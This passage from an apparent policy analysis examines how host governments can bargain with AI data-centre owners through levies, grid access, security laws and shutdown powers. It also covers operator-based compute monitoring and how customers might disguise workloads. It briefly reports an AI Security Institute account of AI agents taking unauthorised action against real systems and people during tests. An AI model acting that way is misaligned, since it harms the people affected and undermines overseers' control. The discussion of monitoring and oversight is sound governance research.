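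The earlier example lets us estimate how much future investment it takes to restrain a host. The host could collect payments worth about 46 today from a site that cost 100 by charging the largest levy the owner would accept. Suppose the owner would then refuse to replace the chips and no other company would build there. If the host kept its agreement instead, it would keep receiving its normal taxes and other benefits from that site and any new ones.

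If each site gives the host an agreed income of 3 a year and interest is 10%, keeping the agreement is worth 30 per site. Breaking it would therefore gain the host 16 on each existing site but lose it 30 on each new one. Keeping the agreement is the better choice only if the host expects at least about one new site for every two it already has.

| Host's agreed income per site each year | Value of that income today | Gain from breaking the agreement, per existing site | New sites needed to deter the host, per existing site |
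|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 6 | 0.1 |

These figures assume that the new sites would open at once. Sites that would open later count for less.

An investor that negotiates very low taxes may weaken its protection, because the host then has less to lose by driving companies away. To be deterred, a host that earns 1 unit a year from each site must expect seven times as many new sites as a host that earns 3. Jobs and payments to the local electricity company also count as income in this comparison, so a tax break is safer for the investor if the host benefits in other ways.

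By this measure, Malaysia has good reason to be careful. AMRO's forecast implies that by 2029 Malaysia will add two or three gigawatts for each gigawatt it had at the end of 2025. That would be enough to restrain a host earning 2 a year per site, but not one earning only 1. By 2029 Malaysia will have far more sites, so it would need many more expected projects to have the same reason for restraint.

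The restraint also weakens when a host has no more electricity to offer. Ireland stopped new grid connections for data centres around Dublin in 2021 and lifted the ban in December 2025. It now requires new sites to have generators or batteries that can match their full demand. Singapore stopped new construction in 2019 and still approves few projects. During these pauses, neither government had much new data-centre investment to lose. Both still wanted other investment from technology companies, which may have given them a reason to treat existing owners well.

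An owner's risk depends on why growth stops. It is greatest when the host country's grid is full but demand for AI stays high elsewhere, because existing sites remain very profitable and owners have few places to move their chips. If demand falls everywhere, the host government has less new investment to lose, but existing sites also earn less, so there is less for it to take.

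## Could a host obtain security or safety terms this way?

A host that can make a data centre's owner pay more could also ask for something other than money. In the levy formula, a concession reduces the largest possible levy by the amount it costs the owner. A host that could take 15 in tax from the site in the earlier example could instead take 12 in tax and require better security, inspections and record-keeping that cost the owner 3. Money is useful to a government whichever company pays it, but a security or safety term is useful only if it binds the company whose behaviour the government wants to change and the government can tell whether that company has complied.

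Some terms meet those conditions much more easily than others. Site terms apply to one data centre and cover its physical and cyber security, incident reports, inspections, records of large training runs and a procedure for shutting it down in an emergency. Conduct terms apply to an AI developer wherever it works and cover how it trains its models and tests them before release. All security terms are site terms, while safety terms are mostly conduct terms. Training records and a shutdown procedure are site terms that also serve safety, because they could help a government notice or stop dangerous work without telling the developer how to train or test its models.

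| Term | Type | How the host could check | Could the developer avoid it by training elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and cyber security | Site | Visit and test the site | No |
| Incident reports | Site | Compare them with the site's logs | No, for incidents at the site |
| Inspection | Site | Send inspectors | No |
| Records of large training runs | Site | Audit bills and power use | Yes |
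| Emergency shutdown | Site | Hold drills | Yes, for the work it moves |
| Testing before release | Conduct | Read the developer's reports or test the model itself | Yes, if the rule covers only models trained locally |
| Training practices | Conduct | Examine code, data and internal records | Yes, if the rule covers only models trained locally |

### Why site terms are easier to enforce

An inspector can walk into a data centre in Johor, check the locks and ask for the log of recent cyberattacks. If the operator refuses, the Malaysian government can fine it or cut off the site's power. Training the next model in Texas would not free the developer from these security rules, because they would still apply to the copies of models held and run in Johor.

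Conduct terms are harder to check because the evidence is usually elsewhere. A developer's staff run most tests before release, often in its home state. If a host objected to how its tenant trained models, the tenant could move training abroad and use the local site to answer users' requests.

A conduct term can also cost a developer more than the site is worth to it, in which case the developer would do better to give up the site. In the first year of the earlier example, the most a host could levy on a new 100-megawatt AI site would be about $600 million. Guards, inspectors and incident reports would cost far less than that, but a rule that delayed a new model's release worldwide might cost a leading developer more.

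A developer might instead satisfy the host with paperwork. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes a similar disagreement about the EU's AI rules. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk assessments, since extra documents are cheap to produce. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes a worldwide standard for the companies that sign it. By the same reasoning, a host that asked for documents might get them while nothing else changed, but the developer would resist a request for a safer model more strongly because it would affect users in every country.

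### Data-centre operators as go-betweens

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for governments to learn more about what developers do inside data centres. Governments would use data centre operators much as they use banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block illegal payments. An operator would protect the models on its machines, record how much computing power each customer used, verify what customers said about their work, and cut off those who broke the rules.

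Suppose a customer wants to rent enough chips to train one of the most advanced models. The operator first confirms who the customer is, and the customer declares what it plans to do. While the work runs, the operator compares that declaration with its own data on the chips. If the two don't match, it asks for an explanation or tells the regulator. The operator could also refuse to start until the customer proved it had notified the government.

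The proposal built on an executive order by President Biden, which told the US Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers and to other countries. They warned that without wide international adoption, AI work could move to places with weaker oversight, a problem that a single host would also face.

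Richardson and colleagues later applied the idea to data centres abroad, where both the host and the operator's home state have legal claims. They point out that control depends on more than a legal claim, including a government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and international agreements. If an American company runs a site in Finland, for example, Finland can send police to the building, while the United States has more power over the company's headquarters and its supply of chips.

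### What an operator can see

Operators already collect a lot of information for billing and maintenance. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found in 2024 from privacy policies and interviews with operators.

| Information | Does the operator have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and location | Yes, but a customer can fake much of it | Who is renting the chips |
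| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, and a customer can hardly alter it | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training or answering requests |
| How hard each chip is working | Some operators | The same, in more detail |
| Code, training data and settings | No | How the developer trained the model and whether it ran a particular test |

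A customer's bill alone can help an operator rule out some large training runs. An H100 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a customer billed for 5,000 of them for 90 days could have performed no more than about 8 × 10²⁵. California's law on the most advanced models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so the operator would know that the customer had not trained such a model on those chips alone. The customer could still have split the training between several operators, so Heim and colleagues want operators to report computing use in a standard form that lets a regulator add up the totals.

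It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. That may not be accurate enough in practice. Suppose 10 of an operator's 1,000 large jobs are training runs the government wants to know about, and the software is wrong 5% of the time. It would find nearly all ten but also wrongly flag about 50 others. A customer could also disguise its work to make it harder to identify, though this would probably slow the work down.

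An operator generally can't see whether a customer tested its model for dangerous abilities, because that would require access to the customer's code or data. A government could ask for a certificate from an approved tester before the operator ran a model, but the operator couldn't tell whether the model on its machines was the one the tester had approved. Heim and colleagues thought that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their secrets.

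There is also a mismatch between who has the information and who has something to lose. If Google owns the data centre, the host's leverage affects the developer directly, but Google would be monitoring itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own data centres, which closes a loophole but adds no independent check. As an operator, Nscale would be independent of Anthropic, but it would need firm legal backing before reporting such an important customer to a regulator.

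### Security laws for existing data centres

Governments have already begun to impose site terms on existing data centres. In October 2026 Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill that requires the largest sites to obtain a licence (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Licence holders will have to protect their sites against intruders and cyberattacks, plan for fires, floods and power cuts, and report serious incidents. About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres are large enough to need a licence. The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. For a 100-megawatt AI site earning nearly $200 million a month, 10% of a year's turnover could be as much as $240 million.

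Some members of parliament worried that the rules would drive investment to other countries in the region, but all of them supported the bill. Singapore still rations new data centres, and in August it awarded 200 megawatts of capacity to four operators. Companies that hope for a share of the next award have a reason to accept the rules, whatever they have already built.

Singapore's thresholds also show that a government can impose security terms without relying on a company's buildings. A data centre needs the security licence if its computing equipment requires at least 10 megawatts. A cloud company needs one if it earns an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The second threshold depends on access to customers, so a company could reach it without owning a large data centre in the country.

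Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in 2024, alongside water and energy. It still had no minimum security standards for them in March 2026, according to *Data centres*, a UK government factsheet on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would cover data centres whose computing equipment draws at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage security risks and report significant incidents, including some near misses. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could enter the premises, interview staff, order temporary security measures and impose daily fines. The thresholds don't depend on a site's age, so existing sites would have to comply too.

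The law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* notes that the British bill follows the main elements of the EU's NIS2 directive, which already covers data-centre and cloud companies. NIS2 requires them to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. But a company answers mainly to the EU country where it has its main European establishment, normally where it makes its cybersecurity decisions. If a cloud company made those decisions in Dublin, Ireland would be the main supervisor of its data centre in Finland. NIS2 may therefore give the country hosting a data centre less authority over its security than the country where the company has its main establishment.

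Australia has gone further. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has covered data storage and processing since 2021. If a company cannot or will not deal with a serious cyberattack, the government can order it to take specific action. As a last resort, the government can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, to work on the company's systems.

These laws suggest that hosts can obtain security terms after construction without threatening investment. Operators already have commercial reasons to protect their customers' data, so the rules require more of what they already do. Host governments also benefit directly, because public services can depend on data centres. When two data centres serving a British hospital trust failed in the heatwave of July 2022, three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems. None of the laws regulates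 how a developer trains or tests a model.

### A power to shut data centres down

British politicians have also proposed letting the government shut down a data centre, or an AI system running there, if the system caused a security breach that posed a catastrophic risk. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed this in an amendment to the cyber security bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), and its backers included Conservative and Plaid Cymru members.

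At the site, operators would have to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report what had happened and reduce the risk of a repeat before restarting. The government would have to explain its actions to Parliament within a week. An operator could challenge some of the enforcement measures in the High Court, which could award compensation.

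The power would apply only to emergencies involving an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. It would not cover a model still in training that only its developer could use. The data centre would also have to be in Britain. If the dangerous system were running in Virginia, British officials could at most block access to it.

Sobel made an argument close to the Carnegie claim in the House of Commons on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). He said that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them, and gave two site terms as examples, cyber security standards and environmental impact.

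Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in the House of Lords in September by proposing a similar power, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

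MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes a proposed amendment, published in August, that would require regulated AI services to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. This conduct term is very demanding, because testers can find dangerous abilities but can hardly prove that a model has none. It would apply to a service based on what it can do, regardless of where its servers are.

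### Have governments traded data centres for safety commitments?

No government appears to have made a building permit or a grid connection conditional on safety commitments from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered both possible investment in infrastructure and the sharing of technical information with Britain's AI Security Institute. But its commitments were non-binding, so it gave Britain no right to hold up a data centre if OpenAI stopped sharing information.

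A later British document, the Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, does offer companies something valuable in return for better behaviour. According to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), developers of "strategic" data centres can get quicker access to the grid if they meet "strict tests", which include high environmental standards and investment in skills. Since delays are so expensive for companies, the government could have asked for a lot in return. The covenant is meant to ensure that data centres benefit the communities around them, and the briefing's summary of it mentions no AI safety conditions.

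The two clearest deals on security and safety were the conditions on chip exports to the Gulf and Anthropic's commitments after the Fable 5 order. In both, the leverage came from the home state's control over exports rather than a host's control over a site.

Britain has also gained some insight into developers' models without threatening a data centre, because its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' cooperation. In July 2026 the institute published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, it recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. The institute offers developers expert testing, which may be a better basis for cooperation than threatening a data centre, but a developer can end the arrangement.

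### Would a company agree, and would a host ask?

A developer might accept a safety term more readily than a tax. Using all the capacity of a 100-megawatt site for extra tests two days a year would cost it about $13 million in revenue, while a tax rise like Finland's would cost roughly $22 million a year. Developers already run many safety tests and may be glad to advertise them. A host might therefore get some useful promises just by asking.

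A company's promise to do something easy is weak evidence that the host has leverage. Stronger evidence would be the company accepting a term it wanted to refuse, such as a pause in training or a long delay before release. But these are the terms most likely to cost the company more than the site is worth, and it could avoid a pause by moving its training abroad.

Host governments also have weak reasons to ask for safety terms. A safer model benefits its users, and anyone it might have harmed, in every country. Britain, with less than 1% of the world's population, would get only a small share of that benefit, but it would bear the whole loss of investment if it drove a developer away by insisting on more tests. Cheaper electricity benefits local voters directly, and so far hosts have mostly bargained over money and power supply. A minister who gave up tax revenue in return for safety tests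 would have trouble showing voters what they had gained.

Hosts acting together would have more reason to ask for security or safety terms and less to fear from asking, since a developer would have fewer other places to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that democracies agree on common standards for transparency and incident reporting, and jointly research the safety of advanced models. Both would be easier to agree on than a joint threat to close data centres. A country that refused to join could still attract developers that wanted to avoid the rules.

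### When the host is the security risk

A host can also use its leverage in ways that make AI less secure. An inspector who can examine a developer's servers might copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND told the newsletter Transformer in late 2024 that American companies would find it "significantly harder" to secure their weights abroad. The researcher Konstantin Pilz warned that a host might let China use the chips or train models on China's behalf.

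Heim and colleagues judged that operators' usual protection and good practice by customers would together stop most opportunistic attackers, but not a well-funded team working for a government. A host government would have an advantage over other attackers because it can demand entry to the building, question the staff and inspect the equipment. A rule that looked like a security term could therefore give the government the access it needed to steal a model. Developers would have reason to resist inspections by a government they did not trust, even if the inspections cost them nothing.

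An emergency switch creates a similar problem, since someone other than the government might use it. In the debate at which Sobel spoke, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee said Norway and Denmark had discovered that hundreds of buses imported from China could be disabled remotely. He was warning about foreign technology, but the same concern applies to a secure line that can shut down a country's data centres. A hostile government that gained control of the line could cause the disruption the switch was meant to prevent.

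These risks depend on how much access the term requires. A host can check fences, backup power and incident reports without seeing a model's weights, and an operator can report total computing use without revealing a customer's code. Checking how a developer trained its model would require much deeper access, so the most informative safety terms could also be the most damaging to security.

### Restricting a model's sale

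The EU can put pressure on a developer that has no sunk capital there by threatening its access to European customers. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported. These rules apply to any developer that sells in Europe, even if it trains its models elsewhere and has no European data centre. The EU has little of the world's advanced computing capacity, but of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. However, a developer can withhold a model from Europe, and Schwab and colleagues cite the researcher Anton Leicht's view that enforcing the Act against leading developers is politically fragile. A small country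 could not easily copy the EU's approach, because developers would lose little by leaving its market. A large data centre might give such a country more bargaining power than its market does, but mainly over what happens at the site.

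## Is a host government stronger before construction or after?

Vernon expected a government's bargaining position to improve once a company had built its facility. A government that controls scarce electricity may already be in a strong position before a company builds an AI data centre, because it decides how soon the company can start earning.

### What a year is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what various setbacks would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre over its life. A year's delay was the most expensive.

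| Setback | Cost over the site's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Doubling of the cost of on-site gas turbines | $168 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

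A delay costs so much because it postpones all of the site's income. The model discounts future money at about 6% a year, so pushing everything back by a year removes 5% to 6% of the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. The model uses short-term rental prices for chips. An owner that had sold its capacity on a long contract would earn less and so lose less by waiting, though a developer racing its competitors might lose more.

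Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project typically takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (leaving aside the war), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures include sites that generate their own power, and waiting for the grid usually takes longer. A grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain. The industry body techUK warns that delays of up to eight years are becoming common.

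A host that can connect a 100-megawatt site a year sooner than any rival therefore has something worth about $550 million to sell. In the earlier example, the largest levy on a site of that size would be about $600 million in the first year after construction. By this measure, the host is about as strong before construction as in the first year after it.

Sunk capital is worth more to a host over a longer period. The largest levies it could collect over the life of the first chips would be worth about $1.9 billion at the start, as much as a company would pay to open three to four years sooner. But a host that collected those levies would probably lose the next set of chips. A company that pays to open sooner gets something in return, so it has no reason to stay away afterwards.

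### Competition between hosts

A host can charge only for the advantage it has over the company's next best site. The UAE's two-month lead over the United States is worth about $90 million on a 100-megawatt site, much less than a full year's lead would be. Britain hopes to connect sites in its AI Growth Zones to the grid up to five years sooner. That could be worth about a quarter of a site's lifetime value to a company that would otherwise wait in the ordinary British queue, but nothing to one that could open in Texas on the same date.

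Competition between hosts matters less when electricity is the main shortage, because companies want every powered site they can find. When chips are the main shortage, a company has to choose where to install a limited number, and hosts compete for them. Some companies need a site in a particular country because their customers want fast responses or the law requires certain data to stay there. A host can ask more of those companies even if its grid connections are slow.

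Companies can also avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, this can let a data centre open a year or more sooner, and the developers of about 30% of planned American data centres expect to use on-site power. On-site power weakens the host's leverage but doesn't eliminate it, since a gas plant still needs permits, as the freeze in Texas showed. Large turbines can also take two to three years to arrive.

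A long queue for grid connections may make a host government look stronger than it is. Developers often apply in several places at once, and industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests "vanish" when applicants have to pay. A government that treats every application as a firm project may demand terms that few companies will accept.

Political opposition to data centres in the United States may strengthen host governments elsewhere. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay puts American sites behind those in the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The pauses in New York and Texas could cause such delays, though a developer can still look for another American state.

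### India's twenty-year tax holiday

India has offered a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data-centre operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year sooner would. They think faster approvals would probably have cost India less. If a typical Indian project opened a year sooner, India would move from fifth to second in their ranking.

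They also criticise the length of the commitment, because AI may change the economy a great deal in twenty years. The theory suggests another objection, which is that India has promised not to use one of the main ways a host can raise its demands later. If owners replace their chips every four years, as the model assumes, a site could be on its fifth set before the tax holiday ends.

India could still raise electricity tariffs, as Malaysia did, or pass security laws that covered every site. A future parliament could also repeal the tax holiday, though companies would then have reason to doubt India's later promises.

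A five-year tax holiday followed by ordinary tax would fit Thomas and Worrall's model better, because India would have a reason to keep the agreement if it expected later payments.

### What hosts ask for before construction

The UK government has designated five AI Growth Zones, each able to support more than 500 megawatts of data centres, according to the House of Commons Library briefing. It offers companies there quicker grid connections and lower energy bills. The zone policy consists mainly of such benefits, and the covenant of October 2026 sets out what the government wants in return.

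Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and the government estimates that the country will need 6 gigawatts for AI by 2030. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) encourages all data centres to meet five tests, but only "strategic" ones get extra help for doing so. The details of the security test in this table come from Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026).

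| Test | What the government wants |
|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Data centres cover the energy costs they create and make credible requests for grid capacity |
| Local communities | Strategic sites agree a plan for substantial local investment |
| Environment | New sites use at most 1.3 units of power for each unit that reaches the computers, save water and reuse waste heat where practical |
| Jobs and suppliers | Developers fund apprenticeships, favour British suppliers and support British AI hardware |
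| Security | Sites provide reliable computing for public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre, share relevant information and join government exercises |

The fifth test contains security terms, but none of the five deals with how a developer trains or tests its models. Britain could still add such a condition. HM Treasury has not yet defined "strategic" and has promised further criteria, and ministers might interpret "relevant information" to include records of large training runs.

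The government has a lot to offer in return. Bot Mutiny reports that the government can reserve grid connections, reassign capacity that other projects give up, and help strategic sites take over connections due before 2030. In exceptional cases it will also allow temporary on-site generation. Help that brought a 100-megawatt site forward by two years would be worth about $1 billion to the owner, far more than better security or incident reports would be likely to cost.

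The covenant also sets stricter expectations for new sites than for existing ones. Strategic data centres should publish annual figures on energy and water, while the government will only "strongly encourage" existing operators to do so. Vernon's theory would predict the opposite, but an existing site already has its connection, so the government can no longer offer one in return for disclosure.

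Critics disagree about whether the covenant is too weak or too demanding. The campaigner Kat Jones called it "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026), and Bot Mutiny found no penalty for missing a test. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* worry that unclear conditions will complicate developers' plans. A year's delay costs about $10 million a week, so a month spent negotiating the terms could cost a company more than meeting them. Publishing clear standard conditions in advance would let Britain ask for more without undermining its offer of faster development.

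Australia published its expectations of data-centre and AI infrastructure developers in March 2026. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it has promised regulatory priority to AI data centres that serve its "national interests", for example by funding renewable energy and sharing benefits with local communities. Neither example concerns AI safety. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would support roughly tripling data-centre capacity over five to seven years, subject to sustainability and sovereignty requirements, according to the British trade-policy centre CITP. Sovereignty requirements concern dependence on foreign suppliers and control over data and systems, which is closer to security than to safety.

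Governments may leave security out of these bargains because they can impose it by law. PublicTechnology (2025) reported that Britain was planning security and resilience rules for data-centre operators a year before the covenant, and Australia's critical infrastructure law covers data storage and processing. That explanation does not apply to safety terms, because neither country's data-centre laws regulate how developers train or test models.

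### Making the advantage last

Once a data centre has power, the host government can no longer bargain over how quickly to connect it. The company might then neglect the promises it made to get the connection. The host can keep some of its early advantage by holding back part of what the company wants, or by agreeing in advance on when the terms may change.

A host government could approve a data centre in phases. If a company wanted 500 megawatts, the government could approve 100 megawatts at a time, on condition that the company had kept its promises on the previous phase. A company that ignored a security term would then risk a delay to the next 100 megawatts, which would cost it about $550 million a year. The government could carry out this threat without interrupting a working site or losing revenue it already collects.

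Phased approval has drawbacks for both sides. The company may need a large substation from the start and will hesitate to pay for it without knowing whether it can use the full capacity. Clear conditions for approving later phases would reduce that uncertainty. However, the company could build those phases in another country, and the government's leverage would still end with the last phase. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a similar structure, with fees at each project milestone, although the fees are meant to remove speculative projects from the queue.

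A review clause in the contract could let the government update its security requirements every few years. An investor would fear an open-ended clause because the government could use it to take the whole surplus. A cap on the added cost would reduce that fear. In the earlier example of a mine that cost 100, the company needed 10 a year, and under an even split it would not build unless the mine earned at least 19.5 a year. If the company trusted a clause that limited new costs to 1 a year, it would build any mine that earned 11 or more.

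A clause providing for periodic reviews would also help the government in a legal dispute, because a company that had agreed to it could not easily argue that new requirements broke a promise not to change the rules. The clause would have to name the subjects under review, because a clause covering guards and cyberattacks would not entitle a government to demand changes to a training run.

A government could offer tax breaks that expire and renew them only for owners that had met its security terms. The timing matters because the government can take much more from a company that has just replaced its chips than from one that is about to. The company should therefore insist on a renewal decision before it buys new chips. A government that wanted a long relationship would have reason to agree, since a company that expected new demands after the purchase would not buy the chips.

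A host government could set conditions each time an owner expands a data centre or replaces its chips. Malaysia's framework already applies to expansions of existing sites. Replacing chips in the same building may not require a new permit, however, so a host would have to arrange for a review in advance, perhaps by issuing an operating licence that lasts four or five years. When replacing chips, the owner in the earlier example would accept annual charges about $107 million higher than another country's for a 100-megawatt site, or about 2.6% of the investment. That would cover security, inspections, records and two days of extra safety tests a year, but it would probably not be enough to make a leading developer delay a new model worldwide.

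All four methods work best for terms about the site itself. The permit applicant may be an operator such as Nscale, which cannot promise how its tenants will train their models, so a government that wanted safety terms would also have to bind every future tenant.

### Is a data centre worth bargaining for?

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that most middle powers know what they want from their data centres. Middle powers here are countries with substantial economies but no leading AI company, such as Britain, Japan or South Korea. His *Datacenter Delusions* sets out four goals that domestic computing capacity could serve: running a few sensitive services at home, meeting all of a country's own demand for AI, training specialised models for uses such as defence, or training models that compete with the best in the world.

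Each goal needs a different kind of data centre. Sensitive services need strong protection against spies, while training a leading model needs vast capacity and rare talent. Leicht wrote in 2025 that most middle powers were planning sites too large or too poorly secured for the modest goals and too small for the ambitious ones. A country that doesn't know its goal will also struggle to choose entry terms, because it can't tell which concessions matter.

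A country could also try to become an "AI oil state" that sells computing capacity abroad. Leicht sets the threshold for this at roughly 5% of the world's supply, because a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about that share of oil production. He thought the UAE might reach 5–10% if everything went well. The EU's planned gigafactories (very large AI data centres) and France's projects would together provide perhaps 2%.

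The one lasting advantage Leicht sees for a host country is the ability to install new chips quickly and cheaply. Chips age, but a country with this ability remains useful to every company that owns them, which supports the case for time to power. He expected the UAE to have this advantage, but doubted that Britain, the EU, Japan or South Korea would, because of their energy prices and regulation.

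A reader objected that renting out computing capacity was simply good business. Leicht replied that middle powers would struggle to compete with countries that could run data centres more cheaply, unless capacity became so scarce that even expensive sites made money. The high rental prices of 2026 suggest that capacity is now that scarce, at least for a time. But a profitable site does not by itself give the host government a say over how a tenant develops its models.

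In 2026 Leicht proposed other ways for middle powers to gain influence. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting the most advanced AI to their governments and economies. Leicht also wants allied democracies to build their own leading models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with him. The annual cost would be less than a fifth of what the largest American technology companies are spending. Governments that owned a developer could set safety terms directly, without having to threaten companies' data centres.

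*Middle power AI agency* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, also discusses sources of influence outside the data centre. It recommends that middle powers keep enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to avoid complete dependence on American or Chinese suppliers. Portability, the ability to move work from one supplier's systems to another's, is central to this. Whether developer or host government, a party that can move its work has less to fear from the other.

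Brookings sees the best opportunity in robots and industrial systems, especially for hospitals, power grids and other critical services where buyers care about who controls the equipment. Japan and South Korea have factories, engineers and production data that American AI companies lack. Owning computers does less to make them independent. Noetra, a Japanese group, is developing AI models for industry, but its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would leave it exposed to American export rules.

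Europe, Japan and South Korea also supply machinery, materials and memory chips that the American industry needs. Unlike the leverage from a building permit, this leverage returns with every new generation of chips. Brookings nevertheless advises against using it, because that would invite a confrontation with the US government.

### Hosts acting together

The best reply to these doubts is that several hosts together could ask for more than one host alone. If Singapore and neighbouring Johor required the same security terms, for example, a company could not escape them by building across the border, whether or not it had already sunk capital.

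The terms would also need to be cheap enough to keep companies from going to a country outside the group. Each week is worth about $10 million on a 100-megawatt site, so a host whose terms cost $50 million over the site's life would need to open it about five weeks sooner than an outside rival to offset that cost. Hosts that agreed on common terms would need this lead only over the UAE or any other country that refused to join.

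Besides common transparency standards, Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that democracies could recognise each other's safety tests, set common rules for testing by outsiders, and agree on taxes so that companies could not play one country off against another. If governments recognised each other's tests, a developer could satisfy many of them with one set of results. That would make safety terms cheaper to meet and give the developer a reason to accept common terms instead of resisting them country by country.

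The hardest choice is whether to include the United States. If it joined, the group would contain about three-quarters of the world's advanced computing capacity, and developers would have few places to build outside it. But the US government could then block terms that it thought would hold back American companies. A group without the United States could agree on stricter terms, but developers could keep training models in the United States and use their foreign sites only to answer users' requests.

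Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a coalition led by the United States. Brookings wants middle powers to work with American initiatives where their interests match, while also building their own capacity, partly through joint public purchasing. It expects that even this could provoke Washington into attaching conditions to chip exports or cloud contracts. Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, may already leave little room for a separate group. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.
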